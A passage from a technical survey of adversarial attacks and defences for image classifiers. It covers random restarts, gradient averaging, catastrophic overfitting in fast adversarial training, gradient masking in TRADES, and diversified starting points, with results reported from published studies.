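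A different robust CIFAR-10 network lost more accuracy to restarts than to longer runs. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes the network, which was first adversarially trained on another dataset. Extending the attack to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Mosbach then attacked it with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images, so the choice of images may explain some of the drop.

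### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

The best-known result against logit pairing did not depend on restarts. Kannan and colleagues had reported that adversarial logit pairing raised ImageNet accuracy from the previous best of 1.5% to 27.9% under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 and at most 10 steps.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) first ran the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. It made the model predict the wrong label they had chosen on 98.6% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

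Engstrom and colleagues found that the defended network's loss was sometimes bumpier and lower near the original image than an ordinary network's. Attacks could still get through this region, but they needed more steps. The original attack had failed mainly because it stopped too early.

The result covers only one released network. Kannan and colleagues accepted it but said that their 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks. Mosbach and colleagues add that Engstrom's team tested a network trained without adversarial training, whereas Kannan's team mainly recommended combining adversarial training with logit pairing. Mosbach and colleagues also attacked another network that Kannan's team had released, this one for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Longer runs with larger steps cut its accuracy from 31.8% to 10.0%, and 100 random starts cut it to 3.6%.

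### Noise as a way to average gradients

Attackers also use noise to smooth the loss. At each step, the attack makes M noisy copies of its current image, computes the gradient at every copy and follows the average:

g(x) = (1/M) · Σ ∇L(x + δᵢ, y)

where each δᵢ is fresh random noise. The attack then discards the copies and takes its step from x. A noisy start changes the attack's position once and leaves the later gradients alone. Averaging changes the direction of every step. The arithmetic resembles EOT, but EOT averages over a defence's own random choices, whereas here the network can be entirely deterministic.

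Averaging is most useful when the loss is full of small jumps. The k-winners-take-all defence, by Xiao and colleagues, is designed to create such jumps. It keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer produces 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, the defence passes on 5, 3.01, 0 and 0. A tiny change to the image could raise the third output to 3.02. The defence would then pass on 5, 0, 3.02 and 0, and the next layer would receive a very different input.

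Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that changing the input by less than 0.1% could make the loss jump. The loss stayed roughly constant between jumps, so the gradient described it only within a tiny region. When they ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A new random start would put the attack in another tiny region with the same problem.

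They then averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. This cut accuracy to 0% for a network without adversarial training and to 0.16% for one with it. Xiao and colleagues had claimed accuracies of 13.1% and 50.0%, respectively. The attack needs 2 million gradients per image, the same number as 10,000 restarts of 200 steps.

Pintor and colleagues later repeated the evaluation on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and their improved attack cut robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. The attack combined gradients averaged over 2,000 noisy copies, a corrected implementation that returned the best image found, and more iterations.

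Averaging caused only part of this drop. On 23% of the images, the original attack had found an adversarial example and then moved away from it, so the corrected implementation alone would have lowered accuracy to about 44%. The two automatic versions of PGD in AutoAttack, which don't average gradients, lowered accuracy to 35% and 28%. The gap between 28% and 9% roughly indicates how much averaging added. At 9%, Pintor and colleagues' indicators still showed that the attack could be improved, and Tramèr and colleagues had reached a lower accuracy with ten times as many copies.

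### Restarts compared with averaging

Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, compared PGD with and without gradient averaging, allowing each attack 2,000 model evaluations per image, divided between restarts and steps. Averaging over many noisy copies of the image at every step would have used these up quickly. Their attack instead computes one noisy gradient per step and averages it with those from earlier steps, giving less weight to gradients from distant points.

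The largest difference was on a CIFAR-10 defence that restricts a network's internal representations. PGD with restarts left 27.1% accuracy, and the averaging attack left 0.0%. Adding momentum to PGD, which reuses past gradients but adds no noise, left 32.4%. This suggests the noisy sampling mattered, although the averaging attack also weighted past gradients differently.

Averaging made little difference on networks with a smoother loss. It lowered the average accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with PGD from 48.4% to 47.0%. Schwinn and colleagues also found that averaging raised the attack's success rate by 21.4 percentage points on an individual network with a spiky loss and gradients close to zero near the image, but by only 0.2 points on one with a smooth loss. The attack adjusts the amount of noise as it runs, and it reduced the noise almost to nothing on the smooth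 network.

In an MNIST test that averaged fresh copies at every step, adding copies beyond about 500 barely raised the success rate. The much larger numbers used against k-winners-take-all may be necessary only when the loss is extremely jagged.

### When more restarts are worth the cost

Random restarts help most when the gradients are reliable but the loss has many local maxima of different heights, as with clean logit pairing. They add computation but little benefit when nearly every run ends at a similar loss, or when the gradients fail in the same way throughout the ε-ball.

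Additional restarts can soon bring diminishing returns, as Croce and Hein found when they tested FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. Going from 10 restarts to 100 lowered average robust accuracy from 46.2% to 45.5% for ℓ∞ changes. The time to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images rose from about 20 minutes to more than three hours.

However, averages can hide large failures. For changes measured in the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all entries, the same increase in restarts lowered average accuracy from 33.3% to 29.5%. With 10 restarts, FAB left accuracy as much as 21.8 points higher than the best attack did, while with 100 restarts the largest gap was 1.6 points.

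For the same computing time, more restarts mean shorter runs. With 2,000 evaluations per image, Schwinn and colleagues got the best results from ordinary PGD with between 5 and 100 restarts and between 20 and 400 steps per run, depending on the test. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) used random step sizes instead of restarts and did better than classical PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with no extra computation.

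Evaluators sometimes treat stable results across restarts as evidence against gradient masking. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) draws this conclusion about a randomised defence whose robust accuracy hardly changed with more restarts. This is weak evidence, because restarts also make no difference when the gradients are useless everywhere.

Restarts against a randomised defence can also succeed by luck, so the same paper reports the probability of a correct prediction. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) suggests fixing the random numbers so that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image. This hardly changed the measured robustness of two defences but lowered DiffPure's from 88% to 67%, so the fixed version isn't always a fair substitute for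 the randomised one.

There is no agreed number of restarts. In October 2025, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* used three random starts per image to check a comparison between two kinds of attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information. The extra starts raised the attack's success rate but did not change which kind was more vulnerable. Three starts are a modest check, since if each start has a 10% chance of reaching a basin, all three will miss it 73% of the time. In 2026, Bunzel compared models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which gets its variety from combining four different attacks rather than from thousands of random starts.

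## Random starts in adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks every batch of training images, so the attack's starting point also affects the trained network. Ten steps of PGD per batch make training roughly ten times slower. A single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes much less computation, but the network can learn to mask its gradients so that the attack fails. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding random noise to the images before the step.

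### How single-step training leads to masking

FGSM moves every colour value by the full budget, which is the most harmful change only if the loss is close to linear across the ε-ball. Training then lowers the loss at the resulting image. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible network can reach a low loss there either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface that bends close to each training image, so that the gradient points towards a harmless input. Training favours both equally, because it measures the loss only at the image the single step produces.

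Suppose one pixel can move 8 steps either way and the classifier errs only at −8. The loss rises to the left over most of the range, but within 1 step of the original value it rises to the right. FGSM therefore moves to +8, where the loss is low. If the attack first shifts the pixel by 4 in a random direction, the gradient points left at both −4 and +4. A step of 4 then reaches −8 only if the first shift was to the left, which happens half the time.

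Tramèr's team studied an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step attacks. On this network, a single-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on an ordinary network of the same design. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in poor directions. Adversarial examples made on the trained network also fooled a separate, undefended network less often than those made on the ordinary one (31.1% errors, compared with 39.2%), so training had made the attack itself weaker.

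Gradient masking develops during single-step training. On CIFAR-10, *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts early in training and by very different amounts later. When PGD generates the training images, the two increases stay similar throughout.

### A random step before the gradient step

To get away from the bent region, Tramèr and colleagues spent part of the budget on a random step:

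x′ = x + α · sign(n), where n is Gaussian noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

They tested the idea on 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. They took the gradient step toward the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table shows the share of images each network misclassified.

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
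|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images, and the ordinary single-step attack barely raised that rate. The random step more than doubled the error rate. It also raised the rate more than a second gradient step did, so a random direction was more useful to an attacker than this network's gradient close to the images.

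Training on the new attack did not work nearly as well. An MNIST network trained this way kept over 90% accuracy against the random-step attack, but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. Tramèr's team instead recommended training partly on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network cannot influence. This lowered the adversarially trained Inception v3's worst error rate under transfer attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, but the network remained vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks.

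### Approaching multi-step training

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reported that a random start prevents gradient masking in single-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) later compared single-step training from a random start with PGD training in *Fast is better than free*. They drew the start uniformly from the ε-ball, took one gradient step and clipped the result to the ε-ball. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

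| Training attack | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 42.37% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from random noise, step 8/255 | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from random noise, step 10/255 | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from random noise, step 16/255 | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

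PGD training was 4.6 percentage points ahead of Wong and colleagues' single-step method, so their claim that the two are equally effective is too generous. But the single-step method took less than a fifth of the time.

They also explain why Tramèr's team had failed with a similar idea. Tramèr's random step shifts every pixel by exactly half the budget. In ten MNIST training runs at ε = 0.3, it gave an average robust accuracy of 34.58%, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. A uniform start raised the average to 72.92%. Adding a full-size gradient step raised it to 86.21% and cut the standard deviation to less than 1 point.

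### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from a collapse that Wong's team named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network's accuracy under PGD drops to about 0%, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training images), while the network continues to resist FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse around epoch 23 in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

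Anyone who monitors training only with FGSM would therefore see a large improvement. Wong's team suggested running a 5-step PGD attack on one batch after each epoch and stopping when accuracy drops. This partly rescued FGSM training without noise, which reached 38.86% robust accuracy. But stopping early left accuracy on unaltered images at 71.14%, compared with about 85% for full training.

They suspected that the training examples lacked variety. FGSM from the original image changes nearly every colour value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network may learn to resist only those changes. When they ran PGD on collapsed networks, the successful changes more often fell between −ε and +ε. A uniform random start also covers these intermediate values.

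### Why the noise helped

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by removing the variety in perturbation values from PGD training. They moved every value to +ε or −ε before training on the perturbed images. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the values in between were not necessary.

They argued instead that noise helps by making the change shorter. Noise and gradient step often partly cancel out, and clipping removes whatever exceeds the budget. For step size α and d colour values, the average Euclidean length of the change is at most

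√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With the recommended α = 1.25ε, a random start gives a change of length 0.89 · ε√d, or 89% of the length of an FGSM change. A shorter change keeps the attack where the gradient still describes the loss well. At ε = 8/255, FGSM without noise makes a change of the same length with a step of about 7/255. With early stopping, networks trained that way had 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for networks trained with a random start. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise found no collapse with a step of 4/255.

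If the length of the perturbation matters, adding noise should only move the problem to a larger budget, because the perturbation grows with the budget. This happened on CIFAR-10, where plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and training with a random start worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, training with a random start also ended with 0% robust accuracy.

However, the noise seems to have helped in some way beyond shortening the change. At 9/255, the shortened change is about as long as a plain FGSM change at 8/255, yet only the plain version collapsed.

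Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured the bending of the loss directly, using gradient alignment: the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ε-ball, averaged over images. It equals 1 if the loss is linear and is near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

The same collapse happened in a network with only four filters, where the cause was easy to find. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and switching it off raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the collapse could not be traced to particular filters.

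GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity between the input gradients at the clean point and at a random point near it. On CIFAR-10, this prevented the sudden loss of robustness seen in FGSM training, even at perturbation budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, but training took three times as long as with FGSM.

### Stronger noise without clipping

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper remedy, which also undermines the idea that shorter changes are the key. They draw noise uniformly from a range twice as wide as the budget, take a full FGSM step from there and leave out the clipping:

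x_train = x + n + ε · sign(∇L(x + n, y)), where each entry of n is uniform on [−2ε, 2ε]

Clipping can undo the gradient step. For example, if noise has already raised a colour value by 8 and the gradient step would raise it by another 8, clipping to a budget of 8 cancels the whole step. This happens more often with stronger noise. De Jorge and colleagues therefore treat the noise as a change to the training image and give the attack its own full budget around the noisy image.

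Combining noise with a gradient step produces perturbations about 1.5 times as long as those of plain FGSM, if the two are unrelated. The method still had 41.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, although under the length explanation these longer perturbations should cause an earlier collapse. Training with longer gradient steps and no noise did collapse. The balance between noise and gradient step also matters. With noise of one ε, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 49.68% for a gradient step of 1.25ε and 0% for a step of 1.5ε.

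On ImageNet, strong noise had only a small advantage over a clipped random start. At a perturbation budget of 6/255, robust accuracy was 17.12% with strong noise, 16.49% with a clipped random start and 0.08% with plain FGSM. At the same budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that training collapsed after three epochs with a clipped random start but did not collapse with plain FGSM. They were unable to repeat the experiment with other random seeds, so chance may explain the disagreement.

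The reason strong noise works is less clear. De Jorge's team plotted the loss around training images and found a smooth surface, much like the one GradAlign produces, which suggests that the noise makes sharp bends less likely. Noise alone gave no significant robustness to larger attacks. Ten-step PGD training also remained better, by a margin that grew with the budget.

### Starts that use more than noise

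Some adversarial training methods store the perturbation from an image's earlier training steps and start from it the next time, instead of from random noise. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* reports that these starts can give better robustness than random ones but need more memory.

*Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2020) tests output-diverse starts. Before the FGSM step, it adds one or two steps that change the image so that the network's logits move in a random direction. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two such steps from a random point gave 45.57% robust accuracy, compared with 45.25% for random noise alone, but training took 55 minutes instead of 26. A single output-diverse step gave 44.05%.

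A difference of 0.3 points is too small to show a benefit, especially since Wang and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs. Accuracy on unaltered images improved more, from 84.01% to 86.40%. They also say their method solves catastrophic overfitting, but all their CIFAR-10 results are for 8/255, where a random start already works, rather than for 10/255 or above, which would be a harder test.

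### Recent explanations of the collapse

Catastrophic overfitting is still an active research topic. *SORA* (2026) lists several families of remedies, including noise and methods that adapt the step size. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it had shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training attack's perturbation in a collapsed network to a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that controls a network's output.

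*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed timing of catastrophic overfitting. Pan saved copies of a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks had begun to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier, an interval too short for a once-per-epoch check to catch reliably.

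Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust through the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. The training loss therefore put almost no pressure on the weights to move back.

After the collapse, the network had 86% robust accuracy against a 3-step PGD attack, but a 10-step attack broke it. Very short PGD attacks can therefore miss the collapse as well.

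Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy drops on held-out images. The underlying training method starts each attack from random noise and penalises differences between the logits of the original and attacked images. Despite the random starts, half of the CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The resets do not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

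One of Pan's experiments shows that a random start can even contribute to gradient masking. When the penalty compared the attacked image with the noisy starting point instead of the original image, the network learned to flatten the loss along the direction of the attack and lost its robustness.

### Masking in TRADES

More steps make masking less likely but do not rule it out. PGD training with two steps also collapses at large budgets, and a longer attack can still fail if the training loss encourages masking. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, minimises

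L(x, y) + β · max KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f gives the class probabilities and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term draws the outputs for an image and its altered version together, much as logit pairing does.

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a 10-step attack at ε = 8/255. The two networks in the table differed only in their random seeds.

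| Network | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network scores higher under PGD, although it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does far more damage to this network than PGD does, which is a sign of gradient masking. Developers often use PGD to choose which version of a network to keep, so they could easily pick a masked one.

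Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven of ten with batches of 256 and none with batches of 512. With β = 6, one of ten runs was unstable at the smallest batch size and none at the others. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6.

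To detect masking during training, they used a measure called the first-order stationary condition:

FOSC(xₖ) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (x + δ − xₖ) · ∇L(xₖ, y)

Here xₖ is the point where the attack stopped. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the ε-ball if the gradient at xₖ held everywhere. A high value means the attack has not converged, which is typical of a rugged loss. But FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it would not detect the saturation seen in defensive distillation.

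When FOSC exceeds a threshold, the remedy adds Gaussian noise to the training images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise makes those batches harder, which is meant to cause a large change in the weights and move the network out of the rugged region. It does not serve as a random start for the attack. On the seeds that had produced unstable networks, the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 14.7 to 4.5 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs.

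The noise may not be the only reason the gap shrank. The procedure also never selects a version of the network with a high FOSC, which would reduce the gap by itself, and some unstable runs recovered on their own. However, in the one run that Li's team plotted in detail, FOSC returned to normal right after the noise was added, which supports their explanation.

### Whether noise cured, delayed or hid the masking

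At small and moderate budgets, training with a random start can produce real robustness. The best evidence comes from Wong's team, who trained small MNIST networks and checked every possible change of up to 0.1 with an exact solver that uses no gradients. The solver verified 96.8% of images for the network trained with FGSM and a random start, and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. Exact checks were too slow for larger budgets or for CIFAR-10, so the evidence there comes from attacks.

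At larger budgets, a clipped random start mostly delays gradient masking. De Jorge's team cite two studies in which longer training made a collapse more likely. Training with their own stronger noise did not collapse over a long schedule, but they had to adjust the noise in some settings. For a wider network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, they had to double it to four times the budget.

There is also evidence that PGD can fail to detect masking. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier, 2020) reports that networks trained with Wong's method often resisted PGD but had no robustness against SPSA, the gradient-free attack. The paper's PGD attack used 50 steps of ε/25 and may have been weaker than that of Wong's team, who used steps of ε/4 and ten restarts. A stronger PGD attack might have defeated some of these networks too.

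Schwinn and colleagues responded with unclipped noise during training and a layer that adds learned noise to each pixel, including at inference. The layer makes the network a randomised defence, and they recognise that attacking it requires averaged gradients.

Noise therefore makes masking less likely but doesn't remove its cause. A single-step attack still tests only one point in each ε-ball, so a network can reach a low training loss by misdirecting that step. PGD exposes most of the collapses described here, but the networks trained by Schwinn's and Li's teams show why evaluators should also use a gradient-free attack.

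## Starting points chosen for diverse model outputs

Restarts are worth the extra computation only if they lead the attack to search differently. In *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) argue that restarts from random noise often fail to do this. Two noisy copies of an image can differ in every pixel and still produce almost the same logits, in which case the attack repeats much the same search. Adversarial training makes the problem worse because it makes a network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input.

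Tashiro and colleagues measured the problem on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. They drew ten starting points for each of 100 images and averaged the distances between pairs, once for uniform noise and once for their own method, output diversified initialisation.

| Average over pairs | Uniform noise | Diverse starts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between starting images | 1.42 | 2.18 |
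| Distance between their logits | 0.38 | 6.41 |
| Cosine similarity of their gradients | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Distance between logits after the attack | 0.57 | 1.09 |

The diverse starting images were only about 1.5 times as far apart as the noisy ones, but their logits were 17 times as far apart. Gradient steps alone don't have this effect, since the average logit distance was still only 0.43 after two steps of ordinary PGD from noise. Most of the variety disappeared during the attack, though the final logits were still about twice as far apart as with noise.

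### From a random direction to a starting point

Each restart has four stages:

1. Draw a random point x₀ from the ε-ball.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. Together, the weights w form a direction in the space of logits.
3. Take two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits.
4. Run PGD, or another attack, from the resulting image.

The steps in the third stage are

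xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇(w · z(xₖ))) )

where z(x) is the list of logits and P projects back into the ε-ball. This is the PGD update with w · z in place of the loss. Tashiro and colleagues set the step size η to ε, so two steps can carry a colour value from one edge of the ball to the other. Using up to 16 steps, or smaller ones, changed the average robust accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

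The earlier cat picture has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. If the first restart draws the weights −0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, the weighted sum is −0.6 · 4 + 0.2 · 2 + 0.9 · 0 = −2.0. The attack can raise this sum by lowering the cat logit and raising the ship logit. If the gradients of the three logits with respect to one colour value are 1, −2 and 3, the weighted gradient is −0.6 − 0.4 + 2.7 = 1.7. This is positive, so the step raises that colour value by ε.

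After two such steps the logits might be 3, 2 and 2.5. Ship is now the strongest wrong class, so an attack on the margin begins by pushing the image towards ship instead of towards dog, as it would have from the original image.

Suppose the next restart draws 0.5, 0.8 and −0.7. The weighted gradient for the same colour value is 0.5 − 1.6 − 2.1 = −3.2, so the value moves down instead of up. This start may take the attack to a region it would not otherwise have reached, even though it raises the cat logit.

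### Results for the same number of steps

Tashiro and colleagues compared noise starts with diverse starts on networks by Mądry and colleagues, using 20 restarts and the same total number of gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 46.06% with noise starts and 44.45% with diverse starts. On MNIST, it was 90.31% with noise starts and 90.21% with diverse starts, a difference of about ten images in 10,000. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network is closer to linear, so varied inputs already produce varied enough outputs.

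The gain on CIFAR-10 is small, but matching it with noisy starts would have taken far more computation. A carefully tuned PGD attack by Gowal and colleagues reduced the same network's accuracy to 44.51% with 180,000 steps per image. Diverse starts reduced it to 44.32% with 440 steps, including two extra steps in each run. This is the best evidence that the noisy restarts were repeating similar searches.

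Diverse starts helped more when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label and there were many possible labels. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network with a thousand classes, they raised the success rate of targeted attacks from 30.9% to 36.5%. On the CIFAR-10 network, the rate rose only from 23.67% to 23.87%.

The directions can also be chosen to target a different wrong class in each restart, as in an attack that Gowal and colleagues had proposed. This amounts to a weight of 1 for the target class, −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. When Tashiro's team used these directions to choose starting points for PGD, robust accuracy was slightly lower than with random directions, at 44.33% on CIFAR-10 and 89.95% on MNIST. Much of the benefit for PGD may therefore come from trying different wrong classes. Random directions did better with Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack.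 On ImageNet, they led to an average distance of 1.32, compared with 2.30 for the class-by-class directions.

### Why the first start can be worse

A single diverse start sometimes does worse than a single noisy one, because its random direction may lead to a poor local optimum. Tashiro and colleagues found that diverse starts overtook noisy ones as the number of restarts grew.

Diverse starts can find fewer adversarial examples than noise after one restart but more after several. Suppose 100 images have adversarial examples within the budget. Starting from noise always succeeds on 50 of them and never on the other 50, so it finds 50 however often the attacker restarts. Each diverse start has an independent 30% chance of succeeding on any image, so diverse starts find about 30 after one restart, 51 after two and nearly all 100 after 20.

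This may also explain why diverse starts barely helped fast adversarial training in Wang, Xu and Wang's experiments. Training attacks each image only once per pass, so it can't try another direction in that pass if the first is bad.

### Six defences and a drop of 17 points

Tashiro and colleagues also attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy each defence lost when diverse starts replaced noisy ones.

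| Defence | One noisy start | Noisy restarts | Diverse restarts | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% | 4.50 |
| Robust self-training | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% | 0.84 |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% | 16.97 |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% | 2.27 |
| Free adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% | 2.19 |
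| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% | 1.98 |

Feature scattering, by Zhang and Wang, fell from third place to last. Its 3.20-point drop under noisy restarts was already a possible sign of a problem, since no other defence dropped by more than 0.80 points.

The defence in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) perturbs a whole batch of training images together, so that the network's features for the perturbed batch move as far as possible from those for the original batch. The network then learns to label the perturbed images correctly. Unlike the perturbations in ordinary adversarial training, these don't aim at a wrong label. The paper lists gradient masking among the known problems of adversarial training.

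Some researchers treat a large drop in accuracy as a symptom of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when the attack gets stronger, and reports signs of masking in feature scattering and the related defence adversarial interpolation. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found a large gap between PGD and its own stronger attack on models with masked gradients.

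A wider comparison, covering 35 CIFAR-10 defences, supports the link. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran PGD on these defences from noisy and diverse starts, with four restarts of 25 steps, and compared the results with AutoAttack. The table shows robust accuracy for the four defences with the largest drops and, for contrast, TRADES.

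| Defence | Noisy starts | Diverse starts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.62% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 56.04% | 43.15% | 34.22% |
| Manifold regularisation | 52.77% | 19.73% | 1.35% |
| TRADES | 54.02% | 53.31% | 53.08% |

On TRADES, all three attacks measured nearly the same accuracy. On the other four defences, diverse starts greatly lowered the measured accuracy, showing that it had been overestimated, but it was still well above AutoAttack's figure. A large drop therefore suggests that stronger attacks will lower the accuracy further.

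A large drop, like the five warning signs, does not identify the cause. The diverse attack also followed gradients, so some of them must have been useful.

A small drop doesn't rule out masking either, because the two direction steps need useful gradients. Masking may have weakened these steps in a targeted minimum-norm attack that Tashiro's team ran on the MNIST network. The average distance to an adversarial example was 3.40 with diverse starts, worse than the 2.96 with noise. The team suspects gradient masking, which Mądry and colleagues had already reported for ℓ₂ attacks on this network.

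### Learning which directions work

Choosing directions at random makes no use of information about the network from earlier restarts. Liu and colleagues attacked 11 defences with 50 restarts per image and recorded the weights w that led to successful attacks. If every direction worked equally well, these weights would have averaged about zero for each class, but they did not.

For most defences, the successful directions lowered the true class's logit and raised the logit of the class the network eventually predicted. For feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, they raised both logits. For manifold regularisation, they raised the true class's logit and lowered the other, so the most useful starting points initially increased the network's confidence in the true class.

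Liu and colleagues suggest that gradient masking may cause these odd directions, but accurate gradients can produce them too. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a first step of 0.6 in the direction that raises the margin carries the attack over the hump at 0.5, and ordinary descent then reaches the error.

Their method, adaptive direction initialisation, uses random directions in the first restart only. It then adds up the directions that led to adversarial examples and keeps the sign of the total for each class c:

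κ_c = sign( Σ w_c ), summed over the successful directions

In later restarts, the true class's weight is drawn from −0.1 to 0.5 if κ is positive and from −0.5 to 0.1 if it is negative, so it usually has the same sign as κ. One other class, chosen at random, gets a weight of 0.8 or −0.8 according to its own sign. The remaining weights are random, which preserves some variety. For example, if the true class's weights in three successful directions were 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4, they sum to 0.9, so later starts will usually raise the true class's logit.

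To check that the signs mattered, Liu and colleagues also ran the attack with the learned directions reversed. Each attack had five restarts of 30 steps. These are the robust accuracies for some of the 11 defences in this test:

| Defence | Reversed | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 59.81% | 59.80% | 59.63% |
| Feature scattering | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
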